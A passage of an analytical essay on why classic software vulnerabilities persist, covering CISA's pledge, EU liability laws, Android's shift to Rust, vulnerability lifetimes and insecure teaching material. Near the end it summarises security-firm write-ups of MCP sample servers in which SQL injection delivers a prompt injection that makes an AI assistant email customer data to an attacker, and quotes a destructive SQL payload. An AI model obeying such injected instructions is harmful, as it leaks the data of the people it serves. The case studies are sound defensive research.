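CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* lists reports from only ten companies, though several hundred signed the pledge, and states that CISA "does not enforce nor verify" it. Of the fifteen reports listed by title, seven are about passwords and logins, and only one, from the internet company Cloudflare, mentions reducing vulnerability classes in its title. More general reports, such as Microsoft's review of its first year, may cover the subject too. Still, this is the pattern we would expect in a lemons market, because customers notice a new login step but can't see a safer query.

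Companies kept signing the pledge. It had about 300 signatories in April 2025, according to Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025), and 367 in June 2026, according to *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026) by the security firm Bright Defense. Bright Defense recommends that buyers use the list to check suppliers. But a company can sign without changing any code, so buyers again lack a credible certifier and learn very little from a signature alone.

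CISA and the FBI were more specific in October 2024, when they published a list of practices that software makers should avoid. The second version of CISA's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2024), issued in January 2025, has thirteen entries, all non-binding. It calls putting users' input directly into an SQL command "dangerous" in products that serve critical infrastructure, and says makers should enforce parameterised queries or use tools that generate them. It also applies the word "dangerous" to starting a new product line for critical infrastructure in a memory-unsafe language when a safe one is readily available. For existing products, it asks makers to publish by the end of 2025 a plan for removing memory errors, unless support for the product will end before 2030.

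Cable had told The Record that in the pledge's second year CISA would require signatories to give up some of these practices. But the campaign's leaders, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, announced their resignations in April 2025, before the second year began. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they had accepted the Trump administration's offer of deferred resignation. According to TechCentral.ie's *CISA's Secure by Design initiative in limbo after key leaders resign* (2025), companies had been urging the agency to scale the campaign back. CISA's executive director, Bridget Bean, said in TechRadar's *CISA loses two more cyber pros in resignations* that the agency was still committed to the principles even as its approach evolved.

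Since then the campaign has consisted mostly of publications. CISA's *Secure by Design Alerts* lists eight warnings to manufacturers between November 2023 and February 2025, the last of them on buffer overflows, and none after that. When CISA announced MITRE's list of dangerous weaknesses in December 2025, it still called Secure by Design one of its initiatives. In its August 2026 review, CISA again urged companies to eliminate vulnerability classes and, as Zorz reports, attributed their persistence more to organisational culture than to technical difficulty. In October 2026 the agency was still recovering from major workforce cuts, according to *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026). The Trump administration has also withdrawn several of the previous government's secure-software requirements for federal suppliers, which had more force than a pledge because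 they were attached to contracts.

The pledge is a poor test of the incentive view because it barely changed anyone's incentives. A company that ignored it risked only a little embarrassment. The pledge's limited results suggest that publicity without checking compliance is too weak to move most firms, but they don't show what a real penalty would do.

### The European laws

Under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, regulators will soon be able to fine the makers of insecure products up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €10 billion could face a fine of €250 million. In the invented lemons market above, such a fine would make insecure copies more expensive to sell. An expected penalty of more than $40 a copy would lead every maker to sell the secure version instead.

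Only part of the act applies so far. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe security incidents, through a central platform. OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) sets out the timetable:

| When | What the manufacturer must send |
|---|---|
| Within 24 hours of learning of the problem | An early warning |
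| Within 72 hours | A full notification |
| Within 14 days of a remedy becoming available | A final report on an exploited flaw |
| Within a month of the full notification | A final report on a severe incident |

The act's main duties to prevent flaws such as SQL injection do not bind European manufacturers until December 2027. Before then, a manufacturer does have to tell the authorities when attackers use such a flaw in its product.

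OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, stresses that when attackers exploit a flaw in a free component, the manufacturer selling the finished product has to report it, not the volunteers who wrote the component. Anderson would probably approve, since the manufacturer earns money from the component and can afford to check it. But the rule does little for free plugins that no company sells.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is enforced through the courts, and member countries have until December 2026 to write it into national law. It extends strict liability to software, so a person harmed by a defective program doesn't have to prove that its maker was careless. Missing security updates can count as a defect. Nobody yet knows how judges will apply these rules to a vulnerability, and Anderson warned in 2001 that arguments over liability might take years in court.

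Other governments are further behind. The Atlantic Council's *Design questions in the software liability debate* (2024) traces the American discussion back over decades, and Martin reports that proposals there stalled over how to define the standard of care, the precautions a responsible maker should take. Complete fixes might make that standard easier to define, because a court could check whether the maker enforced parameterised queries, whereas it could not expect a program to have no bugs. Britain announced in its October 2026 budget that it would consult during 2027 on who should be liable for breaches. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, has lobbied against such measures and says they would stifle innovation.

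As of December 2026, the European laws can't yet confirm or refute the view that weak incentives were the main obstacle, but they will make it testable. If it is right, the cheapest fixes should spread quickly through commercial products sold in Europe after December 2027, and SQL injection should decline in those products well before memory errors do. Counts of exploited flaws will be misleading at first, because makers now have to report cases they could once have kept quiet.

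### Firms that paid and still shipped the bugs

Critics of the incentive view can point to organizations that had strong reasons to care about security and spent heavily on it. Google still found memory errors in code that it had fuzzed extensively. On CISA's website, an official who had worked for the US Army, the intelligence services and the bank Morgan Stanley recalls that all of them devoted significant resources to securing their software, but that the work was "never easy, cheap, or perfect". *Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit*, the hackers' guide to exploiting buffer overflows, appeared in November 1996, and Zabierek and Lord marked its thirtieth anniversary with a documentary series about why such errors have lasted so long.

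Anderson's own paper helps explain how this can happen. In its example, a large program has a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug. A defender who tests for ten million hours will find about 10,000. (Anderson says 100,000, which appears to be an arithmetic error.) That is 1% of the total, so the defender has probably missed the bug that the attacker found, despite doing ten thousand times as much testing.

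A company can therefore spend heavily on finding and patching bugs and remain easy to attack. Anderson saw that a single change might remove much of the problem, and suggested that a new compiler could perhaps eliminate all stack overflows, a common kind of buffer overflow, at once. But a company can buy such a change only if someone has made one that works for its software. In their list of bad practices, CISA and the FBI allow for the cost of moving existing products to a memory-safe language, but not for the cost of fixing SQL injection.

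A defender of the incentive view can reply that incentives determine how fast companies adopt a workable fix, and that the view never claimed they produce the fix. This reply is reasonable but concedes a lot. Incentives remain a strong explanation for SQL injection in commercial products but become only a partial one for memory errors. The reply also risks making the view impossible to disprove, because a defender could always blame slow adoption on weak incentives and a company's expensive failure on an unworkable fix. Avoiding this requires estimating what a fix would cost before looking at how quickly companies adopted it.

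One client in *Security Mindset* doesn't fit either side's argument well. The organisation paid for a security test every year, and every year the tester reported the same cross-site scripting flaw in the same form. Encoding the output correctly would have fixed it, but the developers instead wrote ever more complicated filters to block whichever attack the tester had used last time. The client was willing to pay, and the fix would probably have cost less than years of filters. Perhaps the developers didn't understand the fix, but they may also have been responding to an incentive to make the latest finding go away. Another company that the essayist worked for threatened to dismiss any developer who closed a security defect without fixing it. That rule might not have helped here, because each new filter did stop the attack in the report.

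## The view that old code kept the bugs alive

Old code is another explanation for why memory errors lasted so long. Much of the world's system software is written in C and C++, which are not memory-safe. If the errors are mainly in that old code, they will last until somebody replaces it. A company that leaves its old code alone should then see little improvement, whatever it does with its new code. Google's experience with Android, its operating system for phones, has since provided a test of that prediction.

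### Bounds checks in 1963

The fix for buffer overflows is older than C. In 1960 Tony Hoare joined a small British computer manufacturer, where he designed a version of the programming language ALGOL 60. *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, his Turing Award lecture (Hoare, 1980), describes how he required programs to check every array position before using it, as today's memory-safe languages do. The company delivered the first version in mid-1963.

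Many years later it asked its customers whether they wanted an option to switch the checks off for speed. All of them said no, because they knew how often these errors occurred in everyday use. They had reason to care about efficiency, since a program even one word too long for the machine's memory would not run. Hoare noted "with fear and horror" that in 1980 language designers and users had still not learned the lesson. He said such neglect "would have long been against the law" in any respectable branch of engineering.

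Multics, an operating system conceived in 1965 for large machines with many users, shows that the protection could work on a bigger scale. Paul Karger and Roger Schell tested its security for the US Air Force, which published their results in 1974. In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), they reviewed the published history of its security problems and found "essentially no buffer overflows". By then, buffer overflows were among the most common ways of breaking into a computer.

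Karger and Schell give much of the credit to the programming language. The developers of Multics considered BCPL, an ancestor of C, but chose PL/I. In PL/I, a programmer must state the maximum length of every piece of text, and the program cuts off anything that doesn't fit. In C, a program finds the end of a piece of text by reading until it reaches a special zero character, and nothing stops it from copying a long text into a space too short to hold it. They conclude that an overflow is very hard to cause in PL/I and very hard to avoid in C.

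The Multics hardware helped too. It blocked programs from running data as instructions, and it raised an error when a program ran past the end of a memory segment. It also laid out memory so that an overflow tended to damage unused space instead of the address the program would jump to next. Overflows were still possible, but Multics had much more protection against them than most later systems did.

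Specialists also knew about the attack. Shostack + Friends (2008), a security blog, quotes a 1972 planning study that James Anderson wrote for the Air Force. The study describes how a user could exploit unchecked addresses to overwrite part of the operating system, insert code and take over the machine. New defences in compilers and operating systems left the bugs themselves in place, but the blog post says they had made the simplest attacks hard to find by 2008.

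### Why C and C++ stayed

Karger and Schell trace the retreat to developers' decision, when smaller computers arrived, that security mattered less on a machine with few users, or only one. That may have seemed reasonable while these machines stood alone, but the internet later connected them to strangers. The x86 processors in most personal computers could protect memory by dividing it into segments, much as Multics did, but hardly any operating system used the feature.

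By then the missing checks were hard to add to C. A function that receives a piece of text in C usually gets only the address where the text begins. To check the length, the function would also need the amount of room available, so programmers would have to change the function and all the code that calls it, some of which belongs to other companies.

Speed mattered too, but Kern judges that the slowdown is often negligible, which weakens this argument for most programs. The argument is stronger for operating systems and for software that controls machines. Many memory-safe languages, including Java, rely on a background process that finds and frees unused memory, and this process can interrupt a program at a bad moment. Vander Stoep (2025) says in *Rust in Android*, Google's report on its use of Rust, that an operating system needs the low-level control and predictability of C, C++ or Rust,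 and that Java and Kotlin cannot simply replace them.

This affects how to measure the adoption lag. Hoare's checks stop buffer overflows but do not stop a program from using memory it has already freed. Rust, whose first stable version came out in 2015, prevents both in its safe code without a garbage collector. Android began prioritizing memory-safe languages around 2019, 56 years after Hoare's compiler and four years after the first stable Rust. Rust's release is the fairer starting point for the parts of an operating system that need such control, but it is too generous to the makers of ordinary applications, who could have used Java in the 1990s.

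Rewriting old programs is the most expensive remedy, and it can also halt the work that depends on them. EPICS is control software for scientific facilities such as particle accelerators. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in The IT Nerd's *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* (2026), says that the designers of EPICS valued predictable timing and constant operation, which favoured C and C++. He says facilities leave their installations unchanged for years because rebuilding a control system means stopping the experiments.

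### How bugs become rarer as code ages

In 2024 Google argued that companies could leave most of their old code alone and still get rid of most memory errors. The argument starts from the observation that people find and fix bugs over time. If they remove the same fraction of the remaining bugs each year, the number declines exponentially, like the atoms in a radioactive substance:

```
density at age t = density when new × e^(-t/λ)
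```

Density here means vulnerabilities per line of code, e is about 2.718, and λ is the average time a vulnerability lasts. Google uses an average of 2.5 years, based on Android and Chromium, which means new code has e², or about 7.4, times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, measured an average of 1,501 days, or 4.1 years, in a wider set of projects. That average gives a factor of 3.4.

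| Age of code | Density compared with new code, λ = 2.5 years | Density compared with new code, λ = 4.1 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 67% | 78% |
| 5 years | 14% | 30% |
| 10 years | 2% | 9% |

Suppose a program's developers add a million lines of C a year, and each million lines contains 1,000 memory errors. If an error lasts 2.5 years on average, the total levels off at 2,500, when the developers remove as many errors each year as they add. They then start writing half of their new code in Rust, so they add only about 500 errors a year. The total falls to about 1,420 after five years and continues towards 1,250, even though nobody has rewritten any old code and the amount of C is still growing.

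If the programmers had instead kept writing C and rewritten every line more than five years old, they would have removed only about 340 errors. The two strategies are closer with the 4.1-year lifetime. The program would start with about 4,100 errors, and the rewrite would remove about 1,200 of them. Switching half of the new code would remove about 1,450 over five years and would probably cost much less.

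Google's simulation assumes that the code base doubles every six years and that vulnerabilities last 2.5 years on average. Programmers move new work into memory-safe languages over ten years, slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again at the end. They mostly leave existing code untouched except to fix bugs. By the final year, the simulated code base contains more unsafe code than at the start but far fewer memory errors.

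### How researchers measured the lifetimes

This whole argument depends on λ, which is hard to measure because nobody records when a programmer introduces a bug. Alexopoulos and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt estimated it for 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++, including the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), Firefox, Chromium and the encryption library OpenSSL. The researchers linked 5,914 CVE records to the code changes that fixed them, which gave the date when each vulnerability's life ended.

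To estimate when each bug was introduced, they used a command called `git blame`, which finds the change that last touched a given line. They ran it on the lines that each fix had removed and on lines next to some of the additions. Then they averaged the dates of those changes, weighting each change by the number of lines that led back to it. If three lines led back to a change in 2012 and one to a change in 2016, the estimated date would be 2013.

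For 1,171 vulnerabilities, project maintainers or other researchers had already identified the change that caused each one. The true lifetimes in this group averaged 1,248 days, and the method overstated that average by 117 days. An estimate for a single vulnerability could easily be wrong by two years, but errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out, so the method is good enough for averages over large groups.

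The average vulnerability lifetime was 758 days in Chromium, 2,602 in OpenSSL and 3,169 in tcpdump, a tool for recording network traffic. Within Linux, Chromium and Firefox, the team found no significant difference in lifetime between memory errors and other kinds of vulnerability, so the overall average is a reasonable estimate for memory errors. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) used release dates instead and found averages of 847 to 1,473 days across several collections of reusable software packages.

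Half of the vulnerabilities in the Darmstadt study were about three years old or more when someone fixed them, three in ten were more than five years old, and one in ten were more than nine and a half years old. Google therefore overstates the result when it cites the study as showing that the vast majority of vulnerabilities are in new or recently modified code. Old code is safer per line, but it still accounts for a substantial share of the flaws that people find.

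The average age of the vulnerabilities that people fixed also rose by about 43 days a year. The researchers think this was probably because the code as a whole got older while programmers added vulnerabilities at least as fast as they removed them. The average age would also have risen if programmers had been making fewer new mistakes, since mostly old ones would have been left to fix. But the lifetimes would then have stopped following an exponential curve, and they didn't.

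Earlier researchers disagreed about whether the supply of bugs in old code shrinks over time. As *Vulnerability Abundance* recounts, Ozment and Schechter followed the OpenBSD operating system through 15 releases and found that people reported fewer vulnerabilities in its original code as time passed. Rescorla studied two web servers, Apache and Microsoft's IIS, and found that people kept discovering vulnerabilities at a roughly steady rate. He concluded that finding and fixing bugs might not make software much safer. His result is hard to reconcile with Google's formula, at least for those two programs.

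### What happened in Android

Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, even though most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. In November 2025, Vander Stoep reported that their share had dropped below 20% for the first time that year, based on figures he considered close to final.

The number of memory errors in Android fell too, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). Google had projected 36 for 2024, based on 27 by September. The percentages imply that Android had roughly 70 vulnerabilities of other kinds in 2019 and 114 in 2024. That increase explains some of the fall in the percentage, but the number of memory errors still fell by about 84%, using Google's projection.

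This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the old-code view. If most of the errors had come from code nobody was changing, writing new code in a new language could not have removed so many of them in five years. The errors came largely from programmers still writing new code in the old way.

Android had no comparison group, though, and Google was making other changes at the same time, including making its unsafe code safer, which it says may be why the results were even better than the simulation predicted. The number of reports also varies, and an unusually large number in 2023 led to a small rise in reported memory errors. But the decline lasted for years and closely followed the change in new code, so the change of language was very likely a main cause.

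Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines. By 2025, Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, and Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in them, a rate of 0.2 per million lines. It was a buffer overflow in a component that handles images. Engineers fixed it before release, and Android's memory allocator would have stopped an attacker from exploiting it anyway.

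The ratio is uncertain because one bug is a tiny sample and people have had decades to find bugs in the C and C++ code. Also, about 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the compiler cannot check. But even if Google later found a hundred more such bugs in the same Rust code, that code would still have about 50 times fewer per line than the C and C++ code.

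Google's experience also suggests that safety doesn't have to slow programmers down. Vander Stoep found that Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Engineers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Many of the same people wrote both, which makes the comparison fairer, but they may have chosen Rust for tasks that suited it. A company without Google's training and tools might also find it harder to get started.

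A better argument from the same facts is that old code causes new bugs by determining the language of new code, even if few of the bugs are in the old code itself. A programmer who adds a feature to a large C++ program will usually write it in C++, because the feature has to work with everything already there. Google's strategy suggests that this is true. The company put its effort into making Rust work safely and conveniently with C++ and Kotlin, and gave the Rust Foundation $1 million towards such work. Even so, the change was gradual. Google's programmers added about as much Rust as C++ to Android in 2024, and slightly more Rust in the first nine months of 2025.

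If this version of the view is right, a company can benefit without first rewriting millions of lines, but it has to build a connection between the old language and the new one. It can then rewrite only small, exposed components. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* reports that Google used AI to help rewrite one such component, the image library giflib, in Rust.

The old-code view explains SQL injection less well. A parameterised query uses the same language and database as the faulty query it replaces, so a programmer can fix one query without changing the rest of the program. LiteLLM was written long after parameterised queries became available, and it still had an SQL injection flaw.

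### Old bugs that nobody had found

The decay formula has a weakness that matters more now that AI tools search old code. Researchers can measure a vulnerability's lifetime only after someone has found and fixed it, so the average leaves out undiscovered bugs, however old they are. If people mostly examine recent changes, old code will look safer than it is. Alexopoulos and colleagues considered this objection and doubted that people searched old and very old code very differently. But they also found that four of the five longest-lived vulnerabilities with a known origin were memory-related flaws in Linux, each about 13 years old or more.

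AI has since found older flaws. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Code tool to find several remotely exploitable buffer overflows in the Linux kernel. One had gone unnoticed for 23 years, according to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*. In less than four hours, an AI system found four flaws in EPICS that were between 14.5 and 31.5 years old.

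These discoveries show that old code can still contain serious flaws, but they are weak evidence of how many, because a 23-year-old bug is more likely to make the news than a three-week-old one. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) also warns that a bug's age tells us almost nothing about how severe it is, whether an attacker can reach it or how hard it was to find. To test the decay formula properly, researchers would have to search old and new code with equal effort and compare the number of flaws per line.

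Android's recent totals don't settle the matter either. Arghire (2026), in *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, reports more fixes in that month than the 150 or so that Google's figures imply for all of 2024. But the November total covers vulnerabilities of every kind, and the two counts may not include the same components. Memory errors could rise in number again while remaining a small share of the total.

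### Phones that waited years for a fix

Old copies of software are a separate problem from old source code, and a fix can take years to reach them. Thomas, Beresford and colleagues measured this delay in 2015 in *The Lifetime of Android API vulnerabilities*, using Google's monthly statistics on which Android versions connected to its app store.

The researchers studied a flaw in the way Android apps display web pages. An app could let scripts on a page call some of its functions, but the scripts could also use this access to run other programs on the phone. An attacker could exploit the flaw through a malicious advertisement or by altering traffic on a public wireless network. A fix for a memory error would have reached phones by the same route as a fix for this flaw, though this wasn't a memory error.

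Google released a fix in October 2012 with Android 4.2. In April 2015, 70.6% of devices had that version or a newer one. Thomas and colleagues predicted that the share would reach 95% in December 2017, 5.17 years after the release, plus or minus 1.23 years.

They based the prediction on another exponential curve. For Android versions in general, hardly anyone updated in the first 80.7 days, and after that the remaining share shrank steadily:

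```
share not yet updated = e^(-0.0026 × (days since release - 80.7))
```

On this curve, a new version takes 347 days to reach half of all devices and 1,230 days (3.37 years) to reach 95%. The fix in Android 4.2 spread more slowly than average, and the researchers saw signs that updates were getting slower. The curve missed some details, particularly in the early months, but most of its errors were under ten percentage points.

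Before a phone received an update, Google or an outside open-source project wrote the fix, the phone's manufacturer adapted it, the network operator often adapted it too, and the owner had to approve the installation. The 20,300 participants in a related study had phones from 298 manufacturers on 1,440 networks.

By comparison, vendors produce fixes quickly once they know about a problem. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes bug reports to vendors and gives them 120 days to respond. The median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. Medians so close to the limit suggest that vendors work to the deadline, which fits the view that incentives matter.

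| Delay | Typical length | Source |
|---|---|---|
| From introducing a vulnerability to fixing it in the source code | 4.1 years on average | Alexopoulos and colleagues |
| From a report to the vendor's fix | 96 to 119 days (yearly medians) | *SoK* |
| From a new Android version to half of devices | 0.95 years | Thomas and colleagues |
| From a new Android version to 95% of devices | 3.37 years | Thomas and colleagues |

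The Android figures are from 2015, and phones may get updates faster today, but other equipment still gets them slowly. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (November 2026) described a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most of the software that starts up servers. Anthropic had helped to patch the flaw, but expected that the fix could take months to reach the machines in use.

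Compatibility slowed the Android fix in another way. To keep existing apps working, Google applied the new restriction only to apps built for Android 4.2 or later. Thomas and colleagues scanned 102,174 apps and found that 21.8% contained the risky feature and targeted an older version, so they remained unsafe even on phones running Android 4.2. The feature usually came from an advertising component that the developer had bundled into the app. Google blocked the most obvious form of the attack for those apps too, but only in Android 4.4.3, a later update that also had to reach people's phones.

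## Teaching developers or changing the defaults

Programmers still write SQL injection flaws into new software, and old code can't explain those flaws. Perhaps nobody taught them the fix. Help Net Security's *SQL injection*, an opinion article, argues that the fix is only easy "when you've been taught how to do it right", and that most engineers finish their degrees having learned little or nothing about secure coding. Another explanation is that many programmers knew the fix, or could have found it in minutes, but their tools made the unsafe way easier.

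Better courses should help if ignorance is the main cause. If the main cause is the tools, the people who maintain languages, databases and web frameworks can protect programmers who have never heard of SQL injection.

### What the database textbooks taught

In *');DROP TABLE textbooks;--*, Taylor and Sakharkar (2019) looked up the textbooks used in database courses at the top fifty American computer science departments and found seven. They then checked which SQL examples in the latest edition of each took user input and, of those, which an attacker could exploit.

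Five of the seven books never mentioned SQL injection, including the most popular one, which 16 universities used and whose latest edition dated from 2002. By Taylor and Sakharkar's counts, only 14 of 44 textbook choices were books that discussed the attack.

The examples were much better than the discussion. Only 59 of the 745 examples took user input, and 55 of those used parameters. Most students with one of these books therefore had an example of the fix, often without any explanation of why it mattered. Taylor and Sakharkar worry that such students won't recognise an unsafe query when they find one online.

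The four unsafe examples came from two books. One of them also had the fullest discussion of SQL injection, but it printed an unsafe query and a safe one in the same listing and didn't say which to avoid until two pages later. A student looking for code to copy would have come to the unsafe query first.

This is good evidence of a gap in teaching, but Taylor and Sakharkar didn't look at lectures or the code students later wrote. A programmer can also learn about placeholders from a colleague or a database manual, so the gap may have mattered less than it seems.

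### Code copied from tutorials and forums

Many programmers learn from whatever a search engine finds. For *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery* (2017), Unruh, Shastry and colleagues typed six queries such as "php mysql user query" into Google and read the first five results for each. Nine of the 30 tutorials were vulnerable, six to SQL injection and three to cross-site scripting.

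The team then searched 64,415 PHP projects on GitHub for code with the same structure as the faulty examples, even if the programmer had renamed the variables. They checked the matches by hand and found 117 vulnerabilities. Eight had been copied from one SQL tutorial on Google's first page of results.

Those eight copies show that tutorials can spread flaws. The other 109 are harder to interpret, because two programmers can make the same simple mistake independently. The search also missed any copy in which the programmer had added a line in the middle, so the true number could be higher. Even so, 117 flaws in more than 64,000 projects is a small number for a bug said to be widespread.

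Projects with at least ten stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, had about 0.3 of these flaws per thousand projects, compared with about 2 per thousand for the rest. Unruh and colleagues attribute the difference to newer PHP database interfaces, which the popular projects used consistently. But those interfaces also accept queries built by joining text, so programmers still had to use them properly. Popular projects probably also have more experienced programmers and more people reading the code.

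*Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017) studied copying on a larger scale. Stack Overflow is a site where programmers post questions and answers, often with code. The researchers compared its security-related code with 1,305,820 free Android apps and found matches in 15.4% of them. Of the apps with a match, 97.9% contained at least one insecure piece.

Most of this comes from a single piece of code, which appeared in 180,388 apps. All the other insecure pieces together appeared in 43,941, or 3.4% of the apps examined. The code switches off the check that an app is talking to the right server, so an attacker on the same network can impersonate that server. Developers may have got it from somewhere other than Stack Overflow. If a component that many apps share included it, one programmer's decision could account for thousands of matches.

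*A UK Case Study on Cybersecurity Education and Accreditation* (2019) adds that the researchers may have missed some insecure code, because they called code insecure only if they could demonstrate the problem. The results could also overstate the risk, because an app may use insecure code in a place where it does no harm.

Stack Overflow readers had posted warnings about the most copied piece of insecure code, but that didn't stop people from copying it. Insecure code with a warning generally turned up in apps more often than insecure code without one. The warnings are unlikely to have caused the copying, because popular posts attract both critics and copiers. Insecure answers with warnings averaged 16,534 views, against 10,001 for those without.

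An experiment gives better evidence that the source of advice matters. Acar and colleagues assigned Android developers to different kinds of documentation, and those who had to use Stack Overflow wrote less secure code, as Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) recount in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*

Bad advice can also repeat a bad default. A Java programmer who asks for the encryption method AES without naming a mode gets ECB, which encrypts identical blocks of data identically and so leaves patterns visible. Fischer and colleagues found code on Stack Overflow that was insecure because it relied on this default.

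### Asking programmers to store passwords

A website shouldn't store passwords in readable form, because a thief who copied the database could then use them all. The usual protection is hashing, which turns a password into a value that is hard to reverse. The site stores that value, and at each login it hashes what the visitor typed and compares the two. It should also add a different random value, called a salt, to each password before hashing, so that two people with the same password get different hashes. And it should use a deliberately slow hash function, which limits how many guesses a thief can test. A thief can still guess weak passwords, so hashing is only a partial fix, but like the parameterised query it has long been available in ready-made tools.

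Naiakshina and colleagues gave 20 computer science students a working day to add user registration to a social network. They asked half to store the passwords securely and didn't mention security to the other half. Half of each group used Spring, a web framework with a ready-made password helper, and the rest used JSF, which doesn't have one.

None of the ten students whose instructions left out security protected the passwords, although five of them had Spring's helper available. Of the ten who were asked for security, seven protected the passwords in some way, and four met the researchers' standard for good industry practice. Three of those four used Spring's helper.

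The students' security knowledge made surprisingly little difference. They rated their own expertise on a scale from 4 to 28. The student with the lowest score, 8, was given both the request and the helper, and met the standard. Another student, who tied for the highest score at 23, was given the same helper but not the request, and stored the passwords unprotected. In an earlier pilot, some students added protection after a questionnaire at the end asked about it. They had known how to do it but hadn't thought of it as part of the job.

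Many students said they would have taken more care for a real employer. To test this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues posed as a start-up and hired 43 freelance developers, who believed they were finishing the registration page of a real photo-sharing site (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, 2019). Only some of the job descriptions asked for secure password storage.

| Group | Result | Security requested | Security not mentioned |
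|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Any hashing | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Students | Good industry practice | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Freelancers, first attempt | Any hashing | 13 of 21 | 4 of 22 |
| Freelancers, first attempt | Good industry practice | 5 of 21 | 2 of 22 |

The researchers then asked 18 of the freelancers with insecure first attempts to store the passwords securely. Twelve switched to hashing, and the typical freelancer took about three hours to respond. Most of these freelancers could have hashed the passwords from the start, which fits the earlier section's incentive view better than the teaching view. Clients usually have to ask for security to get it. Doubling the offered fee from €100 to €200 had no clear effect on security, but the groups were too small to rule out an effect.

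Ignorance did affect how well the freelancers protected the passwords. Of the twelve who switched to hashing, only four met the standard of good practice. Eight freelancers in all used Base64, which rewrites text in a different set of characters that anyone can convert back. One of them said it was "very tough to decrypt". *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) reports the same pattern of developers storing passwords insecurely while believing they were following best practice. A better course could have corrected that belief.

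A better tool could have made the belief matter less. Seven freelancers eventually used bcrypt, a hashing function whose library adds the salt automatically, and all seven met the standard. Of the 17 who used ordinary hash functions, only three added a salt and none met the standard. The freelancers who chose bcrypt may have known more to begin with, but one of them had first submitted an insecure version and needed only four minutes to add bcrypt.

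These experiments are small, and they don't show that knowledge is useless. In another study by Acar and colleagues, 162 of 307 GitHub users stored passwords securely when asked, and those with more programming experience did better.

### The sample servers for AI agents

People learn from sample code and also run it. In November 2024 Anthropic released sample servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to other programs. One let a model use SQLite, a small database. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes how this server joined unchecked input to SQL commands, the mistake that parameterised queries were designed to prevent.

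The security company illustrates the danger with a customer-support system, where an attacker uses SQL injection to deliver a prompt injection. The attacker sends a support request whose text ends the SQL command early and adds a second request, already marked as open. The second request contains instructions for the AI assistant that will read it. If the assistant follows them, it emails a file of customer data to the attacker.

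Trend Micro reported the flaw to Anthropic on 11 June 2025. Anthropic, which had retired the sample on 29 May, replied that a retired demonstration was out of scope, so it planned no patch. By then, according to the report, people had copied the code more than 5,000 times.

That figure counts copies of the whole collection of samples described on Model Context Protocol's GitHub page, not copies of each server in it. Ecosyste.ms' *Model Context Protocol servers* lists 660 copies of the same collection in December 2024. Thousands of people copied a collection that contained the faulty server, but nobody knows how many ever ran that server. The GitHub page also warns that the samples are for education and not ready for production.

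Another sample, for the database PostgreSQL, has better evidence of use. It was supposed to let a model read a database without changing it. The server opened a read-only session, ran whatever query the model supplied, and then closed the session. But it accepted several commands at once, as Datadog's *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains:

```
COMMIT; DROP SCHEMA public CASCADE;
```

The first command ended the read-only session, and the second deleted all the tables. A prepared statement would have prevented this, because it allows only one command at a time.

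A researcher reported the flaw eight days after the sample's release. Anthropic corrected the source code six months later, on the day it retired the sample, but the ready-to-install packages stayed unpatched. In August 2025 people were still downloading one of them 21,000 times a week. By comparison, the software company Zed fixed its own copy of the server on the day Datadog sent the patch.

Monthly downloads of the retired package then grew from 100,059 in November 2025 to 312,391 about five months later, according to Pauly's *Why is Anthropic's archived Postgres MCP server still getting 312k installs*. Pauly sells a competing product and says the total includes demonstrations and automated tests. But the growth is still striking for software whose makers had stopped maintaining it. Pauly argues that people keep installing it because the install command still works and many users never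 see the warning, which is on a different site.

Anthropic's engineers had every opportunity to learn about SQL injection, so the teaching view doesn't explain this case well. Developers who start from a sample inherit its author's choices, which makes the sample their default. People who publish samples can therefore prevent many flaws with little effort if they write the safe version first.

Other MCP servers have the same problem. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser used AI to search more than 19,000 public MCP server repositories and checked a sample of the results by hand. They confirmed 93 exploitable flaws, and SQL injection was the most common kind, at 26%. Their estimate of about 770 such flaws across all the repositories is less reliable, because they multiplied the number of repositories by the share of suspected flaws that proved real.

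### When web frameworks began to encode output

The history of cross-site scripting gives a clearer picture of what a default can do. Early web tools left output encoding to the programmer. In PHP, the ordinary `echo` command puts text into a page unchanged, so a programmer has to call an encoding function for every value that a visitor might control. Ruby on Rails, a popular web framework, worked in much the same way until version 3 came out in 2010:

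```
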